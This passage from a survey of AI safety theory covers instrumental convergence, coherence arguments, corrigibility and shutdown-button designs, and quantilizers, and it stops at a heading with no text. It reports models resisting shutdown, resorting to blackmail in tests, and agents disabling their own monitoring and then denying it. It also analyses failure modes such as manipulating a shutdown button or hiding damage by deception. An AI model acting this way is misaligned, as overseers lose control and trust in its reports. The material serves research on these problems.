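These theorems use "contain" in a weak sense, meaning only that the information can be worked out from the agent. For example, a robot could run on a table that lists which arm to raise for each value of *k*. Anyone who reads the table can work out that P is about 0.6, but the robot never predicts anything, and no part of it does the job of LeCun's world-model module. Richens and colleagues say they prove only that the information exists, not that the agent plans with it. A table for every possible goal would be impossibly large, which is a good reason to expect a more compact model in a real agent, but their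 theorem doesn't include memory limits.

The theorem alone doesn't favour designs with an explicit world model, though Richens and colleagues argue that it does because the agent has to learn a world model anyway. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) describes how one network can learn to predict both what will happen and what to do. Such a network satisfies the theorem just as well. An explicit model may still be easier to inspect or train, but a builder would need other evidence for that.

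The theorems show only that an agent must know what its tasks test. A robot with no goals involving the windows may know nothing about them. Under Nayebi's average, an agent can even get some tested questions completely wrong. If 1% of the tests concern fires, failing all of them adds at most one percentage point to its average loss.

An agent can also succeed at new goals without some kinds of knowledge. Richens and Everitt proved in 2024 that an agent able to adapt to many changes in its environment must have learned what causes what. Richens and colleagues compare this with their own result, in which the agent only has to pursue new goals in an unchanged environment. Such an agent can succeed without knowing which of two simultaneous events causes the other. Nayebi adds that even a perfect model of what each action does is not always enough to determine what would have happened if the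 agent had acted differently. A robot may know that pushing opens a door 60% of the time and pulling 50%, but be unable to tell whether pulling would have worked on an occasion when pushing failed.

### What builders and overseers can do with them

Builders can use the theorems to choose training tasks. Varied goals with many steps require a world model, while immediate goals may never require one. If an agent needs memory, builders can include pairs of situations that look the same but require opposite choices. Nayebi's theorem gives the score above which the agent must be telling the paired situations apart.

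The formula also works in reverse. Suppose engineers know that P is 0.5, but the robot's answers at depth 51 give an estimate that is off by 0.3. They can conclude that the robot achieves no more than about 11% of the best possible success rate on at least one goal of depth 51 or less, even if they haven't found that goal yet.

The theorems also suggest that if an environment's behavior cannot be learned in advance, prior training cannot make an agent competent at long tasks there. Richens and colleagues conclude that the agent would have to keep learning while it works, at whatever speed the environment allows.

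The procedure needs only the agent's choices, so an overseer could use it to extract a world model even from a system whose owner keeps its parameters secret. The extracted model should become more accurate as the agent becomes more capable. Richens and colleagues hope that overseers could use such models to check the safety of an agent's plans in environments that people don't understand well.

The number of questions is a serious obstacle. The small world in the experiment had 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state. An overseer could estimate each probability with about five questions by halving the range of *k* each time, which makes about 10,000 questions in all. A world with a million states and five actions has five trillion combinations, so overseers would have to choose a few that matter.

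Overseers would also have to trust the answers. An agent that deliberately raises the wrong arm violates the theorem's assumption of competence, and its choices alone may look the same as those of an agent that doesn't know. Overseers can also ask only about states that people can already describe, so if an agent has discovered something people have no concept for, nobody will know which question to ask.

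## Behaviour claimed for any goal-directed system

The world-model theorems describe what a capable agent must know, but not what it will do. Some AI safety researchers go further and claim that almost any sufficiently capable system with a goal will protect itself, keep its goal and gather resources, whatever its builders intended. They call this instrumental convergence, because agents with very different final goals would converge on the same intermediate ones. If they are right, builders can predict important aspects of a machine's behaviour while knowing almost nothing about its design or its goal.

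### Omohundro's drives

In *The Basic AI Drives*, a paper for the first AGI conference, Omohundro (2007) argued that an AI with a harmless goal can still do harm. The usual example is a robot whose goal is to play good chess. It can't play chess while it is off, so it should try to stop people from turning it off, according to *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016).

The argument in the original paper is longer:

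1. A system with a goal will study how it works and improve itself, because an improved system achieves more.
2. To improve itself sensibly, it has to make its goals precise. A robot that plays both chess and checkers, for instance, has to decide how much each game is worth. It will end up with a utility function, which gives every outcome a number for how desirable it is.
3. It will then act roughly like a rational agent in economics, choosing the action with the highest expected utility. This is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.
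4. A future version with a different utility function would usually produce worse results by the present one. The system will therefore protect its utility function from changes.
5. Damage and shutdown would also lower expected utility, so it will protect itself.
6. Most goals require physical and computing resources, and more resources usually allow better outcomes, as Omohundro's *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) explains. So it will acquire resources and use them efficiently.

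Omohundro calls these tendencies "drives" and expects them in advanced AI systems of any design "unless explicitly counteracted", so the claim allowed for exceptions from the start. It also depends heavily on steps 2 and 3. A robot that plays well when someone sets up the board, but never compares possible futures, has no reason to resist being switched off.

### Bostrom's thesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, reached similar conclusions without relying on self-improvement. He begins with the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. For example, a very intelligent machine's only final goal might be to calculate the digits of pi. He then argues for the instrumental convergence thesis. Some things would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal, for a wide range of goals and situations,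 so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He gives five examples and notes exceptions.

| Intermediate goal | Why it helps | An exception Bostrom allows |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | An agent that still exists can keep working towards its goal | Software that can copy itself may not need to protect any one copy |
| Keeping its final goals | An agent with the same goals in future will go on pursuing them | An agent may adopt a new goal, such as keeping promises, to win others' trust |
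| Cognitive enhancement | Better reasoning leads to better decisions | An agent with reliable expert advice may need little knowledge of its own |
| Better technology | The same inputs produce more of what the agent wants | The technology may cost too much to develop or learn |
| Resources | Matter, energy and computing power can serve almost any goal | Rivals may already hold the resources |

Even a modest goal might not limit an agent's demand for resources. Bostrom imagines an agent that has to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check that there are 32, and then to check again. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but an agent that maximises expected utility will keep checking as long as doing so has no downside and no other action would serve its goal better.

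Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, objects to Bostrom's inference. A billion dollars would help Gallow achieve many goals, but he is not at all likely to pursue it, because it would take too much time and he might fail. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, adds that the degree of pursuit matters. Thorstad would benefit from more money but would not rob a bank, even if he could get away with it. The conclusion that AI is likely to cause a catastrophe requires the much stronger claim that many agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Bostrom's reasons for thinking that resources are useful don't establish this claim. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries, which can seek power without destroying every competitor.

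### Two buttons and four end states

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalised part of the claim by asking which actions are best for most of the rewards an agent might be maximising.

Suppose a robot has two buttons. The red one switches it off for good. The green one opens a corridor to three rooms, and the robot can pick one to stay in for good. Each of these four end states has its own reward. If the rewards are independent draws from the same distribution, each end state is equally likely to be the best, ignoring ties. Three of the four are behind the green button, so a robot that always chooses the best end state will press green with probability 3/4.

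The theorem doesn't require independent draws. There are 24 ways to assign any four different rewards, such as 10, 7, 4 and 1, to the end states. The highest reward goes to shutdown in 6 of these assignments and to one of the rooms in the other 18. When Turner and colleagues write that "most" reward functions favour an action, they mean that more of these assignments favour it than favour the alternative.

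An agent's power in a given position here means, roughly, the reward it could get from there by acting perfectly, averaged over the goals it might have. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the robot's power is 0.5 once it is off and 0.75 in the corridor.

The same reasoning applies to the video game Pac-Man. If a ghost catches the player, the game ends in a single final state, while a living player can still reach thousands of long-run outcomes. Avoiding the ghost is therefore best under most ways of rewarding those outcomes, although few of these reward schemes resemble the game's real score.

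Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents would also gather resources at the expense of others, but they have not proved it. They say they don't yet understand when seeking power leads an agent to disempower others.

The count also depends on how someone describes the end states. Thorstad imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Similarly, suppose the robot can choose a digit from 0 to 9 to display as it shuts down. With ten shutdown states and three rooms, red is now best 10 times in 13, although nobody would expect the display to make a dangerous robot safe. A defender of the theorem could answer that a real agent would see the ten states as nearly the same. Thorstad finds that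 plausible, but points out that counting end states then reveals little about whether agents will avoid shutdown.

### From optimal policies to trained ones

Turner and colleagues' results apply only to optimal policies in worlds with a finite number of states. Applying them to a trained system requires assuming that it compares the long-run results of its actions well enough to notice that shutdown would close off its options. It also requires assuming that the system pursues something like a reward, but training strengthens behaviour that earned rewards in the past, which may produce a collection of habits instead of a goal.

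Training must also produce goals varied enough for the count to indicate how common each kind is. Turner and colleagues accept that designers don't choose rewards at random, but think it may be hard to specify rewards that don't encourage bad power-seeking. Thorstad argues more strongly that a robot whose highest reward is for shutdown will press the red button, even though 18 of the 24 arrangements of its rewards favour green. The other arrangements matter only if training could easily have produced them.

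Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried to narrow this gap in 2023. They assumed that a trained agent has learned a goal, which could be any goal consistent with the rewards it received. Under simplifying assumptions, they proved that the agent is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. This is more realistic than assuming completely random goals, but it still assumes that the agent learned a goal and that training did not favour goals compatible with shutdown.

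### Random desires and Russian roulette

Gallow assumes, for the sake of argument, that a superintelligent agent called Sia has randomly chosen desires, and still finds little support for Bostrom's list. If Sia faces only one choice, between two actions, it is as likely to prefer one as the other, even if one means survival and the other death.

Gallow does find three biases in Sia, which tends to leave less to chance, to keep its desires, and to choose actions that allow more choices later. The last agrees with the result for the robot with two buttons. However, favouring more choices can lead Sia to risk death. Suppose Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one in six chance of death. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. Only one plan takes the safe option immediately, while many begin with roulette, so Sia is more likely to play roulette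 if its desires are random. Gallow concludes that the convergence thesis contains "grains of truth" but is "mostly false".

Hardly any developer would train a machine that likes Russian roulette, so this example also shows that random desires are very different from the desires training produces. This difference weakens both Gallow's case against convergence and Turner and colleagues' case for it.

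Gallow considers keeping one's goals the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. If Sia keeps its desires, it can later choose the better of two outcomes, whereas new desires would lead it to one particular outcome. When the values of the three outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution, keeping its desires is better two times in three.

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. A chess robot that abandons chess at noon was pursuing its goal properly until then, and afterwards it has no chess goal to fail at. But a robot that plans ahead could see at eleven o'clock that it will play fewer games if its goal changes, so it has a reason to prevent the change. The objection is therefore strongest for agents that don't plan far ahead.

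In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) partly defends convergence against Gallow and Thorstad. He treats power as the range of results an agent can bring about, including results it can only make more or less likely. If one position offers everything another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it. Survival usually meets this condition, because a surviving agent can get the same results as a dead one by doing nothing.

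Most real choices involve trade-offs, which may make it impossible to say which position gives an agent more power. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In position A, the agent can rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. In position B, it can give any one of them a probability of 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each.

| Agent | Chance of a good outcome in A | Chance of a good outcome in B |
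|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three of the four outcomes are good | 100% | 83% |
| Hard to please: only one outcome is good | 33% | 50% |

Predicting the agent's choice therefore requires some knowledge of its goals. Tarsney thinks the instrumental convergence thesis is more useful for prediction if an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty, because nearly every agent that maximises expected utility would find that attractive. The thesis may be of very little use for prediction in a world with many powerful competitors, where seeking power takes substantial resources and is risky. Tarsney does not claim that real AI systems will have random goals.

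### Must capable agents maximise expected utility?

Omohundro, Gallow and Tarsney all analyse agents that maximise expected utility. The usual argument for expecting capable agents to do this is that any other agent can lose out by its own standards. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky gives the example of someone who prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco, and Berkeley to San Jose. If each taxi ride costs $20, this person can spend $60 and end up back where they started. On this view, a capable agent would avoid such waste, and a family of "coherence theorems" shows that its choices must then fit a utility function.

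In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) replies that none of the theorems people cite proves this. The best known, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, shows that an agent's preferences fit expected utility exactly when they meet four conditions. It doesn't cover losses. The complete class theorem covers avoidable losses, but it assumes the agent can already compare all its options.

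Thornley focuses on this assumption, known as completeness. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may prefer neither. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer the egg. If they still have no preference with the dollar added, their preferences have a gap, and no utility function can represent them. The album would need the same number as both the egg alone and the egg with a dollar, but the egg with a dollar must have a higher number than the egg alone.

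Such a gap could lead to a loss. The person might turn down the egg with a dollar to get a choice between the album and the egg alone, then pick the egg and end up a dollar worse off than if they had taken the first offer. Thornley shows that a simple policy prevents this. The agent never takes anything it considers worse than an option it has already turned down, so here it would take the album. This policy never requires the agent to act against its preferences, provided that they are otherwise consistent and that the agent knows which offers are coming and can predict its own later choices. Some proposals for machines that accept shutdown rely on such gaps.

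A commenter on Thornley's post replied that the theorems are real and that Thornley needs a stronger case against completeness. Other critics use "coherence theorem" for any proof that avoiding some kind of loss requires some kind of consistency. Such theorems exist, but the agent in Omohundro's argument must maximise expected utility, which requires completeness.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, had raised a different objection, that any behaviour maximises some utility function. A robot that only twitches maximises one that assigns the highest utility to exactly those twitches. Proving that an agent maximises *something* therefore doesn't show that it will seek resources. Wentworth's *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024) covers values that depend only on the state of the world at one final time, which rules out valuing the twitches themselves.

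*Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) defends, against Shah, the weaker conclusion that coherence arguments reveal a pressure towards pursuing goals consistently. This seems reasonable for training that penalises wasted effort. But an agent that follows Thornley's policy wastes nothing by having gaps in its preferences, so this pressure may not remove those gaps.

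### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

Researchers can now compare these arguments with the behaviour of real systems. In 2025, Palisade Research reported that some language models interfered with a shutdown to finish a task, sometimes despite instructions not to. The same year, Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes resorted to blackmail in fictional scenarios where they faced replacement.

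In October 2026, OpenAI described two cases in which its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring. One agent later denied doing so, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). The agents had treated routine instructions as permission. Reuters' *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026) adds that the incidents happened during internal coding tasks and that OpenAI did not consider them its most severe. OpenAI suggested the cause could be "benign" over-persistence, meaning the agents were too determined to finish their tasks, but it had no satisfying explanation. Zorz (2026), in *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*, also describes the reason as unknown.

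Over-persistence would be consistent with instrumental convergence. Omohundro's chess robot resists the off switch only because being switched off would stop it from playing chess. An agent that disables a monitor because the monitor blocks a coding task fits the argument well, even if the agent has no general goal of escaping supervision.

Other explanations fit less well. The agents may have misunderstood what they had permission to change. Training may have rewarded removing obstacles so often that the agents do it out of habit, even when it doesn't help. In the shutdown tests, models may also have imitated the many stories about machines that refuse to be turned off. Over-persistence explains the false denial less well, but models also make ordinary mistakes when they describe their own work.

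Experiments can help separate these explanations. An agent that disables monitoring to help with its task should do so more often when the monitor blocks the task. An agent that misunderstood its instructions should stop when it gets clearer ones. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found in 2025 that the models they tested stopped resisting shutdown once the instructions made clear that shutdown took priority over the task. This suggests confusion about priorities more than a desire to survive. Palisade's results with explicit instructions suggest that confusion may not explain every case.

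The evidence so far shows that current agents sometimes behave as the convergence thesis predicts, but not that they do so for the reason the thesis gives. OpenAI's two cases involved coding agents from one company, so they are weak evidence about whether systems with very different goals would behave alike. The two incidents also do not show how often agents leave their monitoring alone.

### Designing for a tendency

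Even if instrumental convergence is only a tendency, it gives builders a reason to reject the common design in which a harmless goal is the system's only protection. A goal such as "fix the bugs in this program" includes nothing about the software that monitors the agent, so it gives the agent no reason to leave that software alone. The builder has to add such a reason or make the monitoring software impossible for the agent to change.

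Applying the principle of least privilege is a simple precaution. A coding agent rarely needs the right to change the system that monitors it, so the builder can withhold that right without first deciding whether the agent has a drive to protect itself. The builder can also test the agent on tasks that it could finish faster by disabling a monitor or ignoring a request to stop. Good results would be reassuring about similar tasks, but less so about situations where the agent has far more power. Tarsney's analysis suggests that the tendency would be strongest in those situations, which gives builders another reason to limit how much an agent can control.

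The claim is much less useful for deciding how much protection is justified, because that depends on how likely a particular system is to resist its operators, and neither Omohundro nor Bostrom gives a probability. There is a precise figure of 3 in 4 for the robot with two buttons, but a builder could change it to 3 in 13 by adding a display.

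## Principles proposed for making general intelligence safe

Withholding rights from an agent doesn't remove its reasons for wanting them. Some safety researchers have therefore looked for principles about what a system should try to do and how hard it should try. Arbital lists four aims for the whole AI that meet its conditions for being called a "principle". Two have led to mechanisms precise enough for people to prove where they work and fail.

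### Arbital's four principles

Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle* holds that "the human operators and the AGI should never come into conflict". Under this principle, builders who don't want an AI to use the internet should build one that wouldn't use it even if it could. They may also disconnect its computers, but only as a fallback. If they relied on disconnection while the AI searched for another way to connect, safety would depend on the search finding nothing, so they would have to anticipate every possible route.

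Under the minimality principle, the first AGI should do only what is needed to prevent later ones from destroying the world, using the least dangerous kinds of thinking. A plan that needs only engineering is better than one that requires detailed predictions of people, because an AI that can predict people well may also be able to manipulate them. The principle assumes that the first AGI will have to take some decisive action, which is a contested forecast. Builders who reject that forecast can still follow the advice to use no more optimisation than a task needs, which resembles the security principle of least privilege, where a program gets only the rights it needs.

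The understandability principle is that builders are safer the more they understand about their AI. It is the vaguest of the four principles, but it does favour some designs, such as storing an AI's preferences in a form people can read.

Arbital's *Separation from hyperexistential risk* concerns outcomes worse than everyone's death. An AGI that knew exactly what people value would also have the information to work out what they would hate most. If an error reversed the sign of its goal, it would pursue that. Someone could also try to blackmail it by threatening to bring about the worst outcome it could represent.

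*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., OpenAI, 2019) describes a case in which a programming mistake flipped the sign of a language model's reward during training. People had given sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model learned to write only sexually explicit text.

One suggested fix is to add a decoy to the AI's goals that makes a piece of paper with a certain code written on it the worst possible outcome, so that an AI with a reversed goal would just print paper. According to Arbital, this would probably fail because, before any reversal, the AI would notice that the decoy was the only likely cause of such papers and would have a reason to delete it. The page instead recommends never giving an early AGI a full account of human values. For example, people who label its training examples could mark death and everything worse than death as just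 "bad".

Readers of the page raised two good objections. An AI that cannot tell death from something worse would make poor decisions for a severely ill person who wants to die. It may also be impossible to teach an AI what people value without teaching it what they hate, because valuing something means preferring it to something else.

### A button the AI has no reason to touch

The non-adversarial principle has led to research on corrigibility, the property of not resisting correction, modification or shutdown by the people responsible for a system. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) also requires a corrigible agent not to deceive or manipulate those people. The agent should repair broken safety measures, or at least report them, and any new agents it builds should be corrigible too.

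They consider penalties for bad behaviour an obvious but unsatisfactory approach. If an agent gains by misleading its programmers but loses points for "deception", it has a reason to look for ways of misleading them that the definition of deception doesn't cover. Even if it finds none, the builders have written a program that looks for ways to harm them. They compare the penalties to a refrigerating element added to a toaster to stop it burning bread.

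They studied a shutdown button as a small test case. The agent acts once, the programmers decide whether to press the button, and the agent acts again. The builders have a normal utility function, U_N, which may contain mistakes, and a shutdown utility function, U_S, which rewards shutting down safely. They need to combine these into one function that meets five conditions:

1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
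2. It has no reason to prevent a press.
3. It has no reason to cause one.
4. It builds other agents only if they also obey the button.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

The simplest combination uses U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if somebody does. Suppose a warehouse robot earns 10 points for a full shift, and there is a 50% chance someone will press the button. The robot can block the button by giving up one point's worth of work, or make sure someone presses it, perhaps by alarming the staff. Its expected score depends on the reward for shutting down.

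| Reward for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Block the button | Cause a press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 9 | 2 |
| 10 | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| 20 | 15 | 9 | 20 |

If the reward is too low, the robot blocks the button. If it is too high, the robot tries to get itself shut down, possibly by doing something dangerous. At exactly 10 points, it gains nothing from blocking the button or from getting itself shut down. But the builders would have to know in advance how many points the robot will expect to earn, and that number changes as it works.

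### Utility indifference and how it fails

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, had already considered a similar problem. He imagined someone with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of defection. A clever AI would try to take control of the detonator or the person, so Armstrong wanted to make it indifferent. Soares and colleagues use a version of his method that adjusts the shutdown reward automatically:

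U = U_N if nobody presses the button,

U = U_S + f(a) if somebody does,

where *a* is the agent's action before the programmers decide. The correction is

f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a],

and E means the expected value. The correction pays the agent everything it would have expected to earn without a press, and takes away what it expects to earn from shutting down. The total is the same either way.

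This design meets the first condition. The correction is already fixed when the agent chooses its final action, so its best choice is to shut down properly. The agent also won't give up anything, however small, to change the probability that the button is pressed. Until the programmers decide, it acts exactly like an ordinary agent that believes nobody will press the button.

That belief causes trouble with the fourth condition. Suppose the agent is writing software for construction machinery, and leaving out the emergency stop would save time worth 0.01 points. If the button were pressed, machinery that kept running would subtract 1,000 points.

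| | With an emergency stop | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Expected normal score if nobody presses | 10 | 10.01 |
| Expected shutdown score after a press | 0 | −1,000 |
| Correction | 10 | 1,010.01 |
| Total after a press | 10 | 10.01 |

Because the correction fully compensates the agent for the disaster, the agent leaves out the emergency stop. It would do so no matter how small the saving or how large the damage.

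The agent can also gain by arranging for its button to be pressed after bad news. Suppose it earns 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it just watches, it expects 5 points. If it builds an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the agent values this plan at 10 points. An agent that cannot reach its own button might commit to doing something destructive after any disappointment, so that people will press the button.

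Soares and colleagues thought a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might solve the coin problem. They considered the missing emergency stop harder to fix, because compensating the agent is central to the method. The fourth and fifth conditions also conflict, since preserving the shutdown function takes effort the agent could put toward its normal goal. The conditions don't specify how much effort to devote to this. An agent that put preserving the function above everything else might use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

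### Later shutdown proposals

Arbital's *Utility indifference* describes several attempts to repair the method. In one, the agent always treats the probability of a button press as 25%, whatever it really is. An agent facing an asteroid with a 99% chance of hitting the Earth can then commit to pressing the button if it hits, and will act as if this had cut the chance of an impact to 25%. Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor considered having the agent use the true probability of a press given its chosen action. In the simpler version of their rule, the asteroid case has no stable answer, because each choice changes the probability that justified it.

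The problem is easier for some simple learning programs. Laurent Orseau and Armstrong showed in 2016 that a common method called Q-learning doesn't teach an agent to avoid interruptions. It rates each situation by the best action available next, so a forced pause doesn't lower the rating. A related method, Sarsa, uses the action taken next instead, so an agent can learn to avoid places where people interrupt it. A small change to Sarsa fixes this. These results assume that the agent cannot rewrite its own program.

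*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) presents a safety layer for agents of any capability and proves that it works in a large set of "non-hostile universes". The layer gives agents a reason to protect its key elements, which the 2015 design did not. The proof doesn't cover worlds containing forces strong enough to break the layer, and Holtman left open how an agent should behave after a successful attack.

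*Shutdown seeking AI* (2024) drops the third condition and gives the AI shutdown as its final goal. If such an AI escaped human control and reached its off button, it would shut itself down, which would also warn people of what it could do. To get work from it, builders would have to keep the button out of reach until it finished. The AI would then have a reason to manipulate people into shutting it down early, as Soares and colleagues had warned. The paper argues that this problem is not so serious, but that holds only if doing the work is always an easier way to get shut down than threatening someone.

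These mechanisms are much easier to check than the principle that inspired them, since a mathematician can find the missing emergency stop in a few lines of algebra, while "never come into conflict" is too imprecise to calculate with. But the mathematics describes agents that maximise a utility function written by their builders. Today's language models learn their behaviour in training, and nobody knows how to give one an exact utility function, so even a perfect formula would not yet be a method for building a corrigible model.

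### Mild optimisation

The minimality principle has led to research on getting an AI to do a job adequately and then stop. Arbital's *Mild optimization* gives the example of an AI told to paint one car pink. Even if its reward is limited to a single car, the AI could keep painting cars to become slightly more certain of success, much as Bostrom's agent keeps checking its 32 paperclips.

Builders could instead tell it to accept any plan with at least a 95% chance of success, an approach called satisficing. This allows moderate plans but doesn't rule out extreme ones. A plan to convert every available factory to painting cars also has at least a 95% chance of success. So does a plan to build a second AI that maximises the number of pink cars, which may be the easiest plan to find.

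Jessica Taylor proposed a more exact rule in *Quantilizers* (2016). The builders start with a base distribution, which gives each possible action a probability, such as how likely a person would be to choose it. The quantilizer ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction *q* of the probability, and picks at random from what is left. If *q* is 0.01, it picks from the best 1% of what a person might do. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Taylor worked, described the result in *New paper* (2015) as a compromise between a person and a maximiser.

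### The limit on a quantilizer's expected cost

Suppose each action *a* has a cost c(a), which is never negative and which the builders left out of the utility function. Let γ(a) be the probability of the action in the base distribution and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer chooses it. The quantilizer discards all but a fraction *q* of the probability and scales the rest up to 100%, so no action can become more than 1/*q* times as likely as before:

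Q(a) ≤ γ(a) / *q*.

Multiplying both sides by the cost and adding up over all actions gives

expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/*q*) × expected cost of the base distribution.

With *q* = 0.01, the expected cost is at most 100 times that of the base distribution. The proof doesn't require knowing what the costs are or which actions have them.

Suppose an AI that trades shares can choose among a million plans, all equally likely in the base distribution. One plan crashes the market and costs other people $1 million. It also makes the most money for the AI's owner, so it ranks first.

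| Way of choosing | Plans it chooses from | Chance of a crash | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base distribution | 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | $1 |
| Quantilizer, *q* = 0.1 | 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | $10 |
| Quantilizer, *q* = 0.01 | 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | $100 |
| Maximiser | 1 | Certain | $1 million |

The damage here equals the limit, so no smaller multiple would hold in every case. Taylor also proved that no other method with the same guarantee can achieve higher expected utility.

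The guarantee depends on the base distribution. If one human plan in 200 caused a crash, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 might cause a crash half the time. The guarantee also covers only one choice, so if an agent quantilizes three actions in a row, a particular sequence can become a million times (100 × 100 × 100) as likely as under the base distribution. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games.

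A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 is also not very powerful. It does roughly as well as a person who thinks of a hundred plans and picks the best. If nobody would find a cure for a disease in a hundred attempts, the quantilizer probably won't either. Builders can lower *q* to get better results, but *Embedded Agency* (2019) cautions that performance seems to improve as the risk grows, until the system fails, possibly without warning.

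Researchers disagree about whether a quantilizer would stay mild. Arbital calls it an advance on satisficing because it is less willing than a satisficer to turn itself into a maximiser. *Embedded Agency* points out that it has no special reason to keep its method when it improves itself or builds new agents. Both points follow from the bound, which makes a quantilizer unlikely to build a maximiser if people hardly ever do so, but gives no other protection. People now hand work to AI agents every day, so a base distribution drawn from current human behaviour would offer much less protection than one from 2016.

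Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested quantilization in three simple games where the stated reward differed from the real aim. In one, a one-legged robot was meant to stay up and hop forwards but was rewarded for leaning forwards. An agent trained to maximise the reward leaned and fell over. Quantilizers, which learned from the best-scoring human demonstrations, beat the maximisers in all three games. The quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 also did much better at hopping than simple imitation of all the demonstrations, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two games, including pinball, the only one where the theory gave a guarantee. One possible reason is that the trained networks only approximated a true quantilizer.

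The theory also assumes that the effects left out of the utility function can be very bad but not extremely good. If they can be good or bad without limit, only imitation has a guarantee. *When to use quantilization* considers this second case more realistic for a fully general, autonomous task, because actions can have complicated effects far into the future. Quantilization is therefore better suited to narrower tasks that people can already do nearly well enough and in which their mistakes are rarely disastrous.

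### The 2022 exchange over corrigibility principles

In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-author of *Corrigibility*, published a long list of reasons to expect AGI to be lethal. When a popular comment claimed that many others could have written it, he challenged readers to list principles for building a limited, corrigible AI before he published his own. He said he had invented nearly every existing principle of this kind except quantilization and myopia, though he doubted that the test would persuade anyone.

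His list appeared in a work of fiction, as the emergency plan of an imaginary civilisation. *corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan*, a forum post, reprints it. It contains more than a dozen principles, including these:

| Principle | Advice to the builder |
|---|---|
| Myopia | Break the work into short stages, and have no stage look beyond its own result |
| Conservatism | If an ordinary banana will do, don't use a genetically engineered one |
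| Whitelisting | Specify what is allowed instead of what is forbidden |
| Operator-looping | Have people do any crucial step that they can do themselves |
| Separate questioners | Use a separate component to check plans for long-range effects |
| Low impact | Look for plans with few effects beyond those that almost any ordinary way of doing the task would have |

Some of these principles are easy to check. Engineers can see whether a person carries out a particular step, or whether the component that checks plans also helps to write them. Low impact is much harder to check because nobody has a satisfactory mathematical definition of "impact" for an AI that learns its own model of the world.

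Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied that a list of corrigibility principles was at the wrong level of abstraction for either building or thinking about such a system. An entry like "shuts down when asked" describes a corrigible system without helping anyone make one. Christiano wanted to know what it is about a system's training or operation that leads to corrigible behaviour. He gave the example of an assistant that breaks a valuable vase while cleaning a house. It could:

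1. tell the owner
2. clean up and say nothing
3. make a weak attempt to hide the damage
4. buy an identical vase and lie so well that the owner never finds out

The owner would rate each of the first three options lower than the one before, but would rate the fourth highest because nothing seems wrong. Small steps away from honesty therefore lower the rating, and only a large, successful deception raises it. Christiano thinks this gap between honesty and successful deception makes corrigibility a fairly natural category, so builders may not need a perfect definition of it. However, he doubted that the gap would reliably stop training from reaching the fourth option. Another participant was also unsure how the gap would help anyone keep a powerful system on the right side of it.

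The researcher Jan Kulveit tried to reconcile the two views by describing corrigible and incorrigible behaviour as two valleys that a system might settle into. On this view, a principle should name a design feature that makes the corrigible valley harder to leave, the incorrigible one harder to reach or less deadly, or the route between them harder to find. "A corrigible AI does not try to hypnotise you" does not qualify because, although probably true, it gives engineers nothing to design. "Make the valley deeper" is too general. Low impact would often qualify, because an elaborate deception usually requires changing many things in the world. In Christiano's fourth option, for example, the assistant has to find, buy and place another vase.

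Kulveit's standard adds a useful condition to Arbital's, because a statement can inspire several proposals and still describe only the result that everyone wants. But even something people can design may be hard to judge by Kulveit's standard, since nobody can yet measure how close a trained system is to incorrigible behaviour.

Another reply separated principles that guide designers from goals that the system pursues while running, and warned that some of its own suggestions would be dangerous as goals. For example, a designer who follows the principle of low impact chooses a modest plan over a drastic one, but an AI with the goal of minimising its impact might cure a patient's cancer and then make sure that the patient died, because a living patient would go on to affect the world. The reply also proposed that systems stop and report an error at any sign of a problem. It expected a system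 that followed all its principles to do nothing useful at first, although the designers would gradually learn from the error messages what they had misunderstood.

### Russell's three principles

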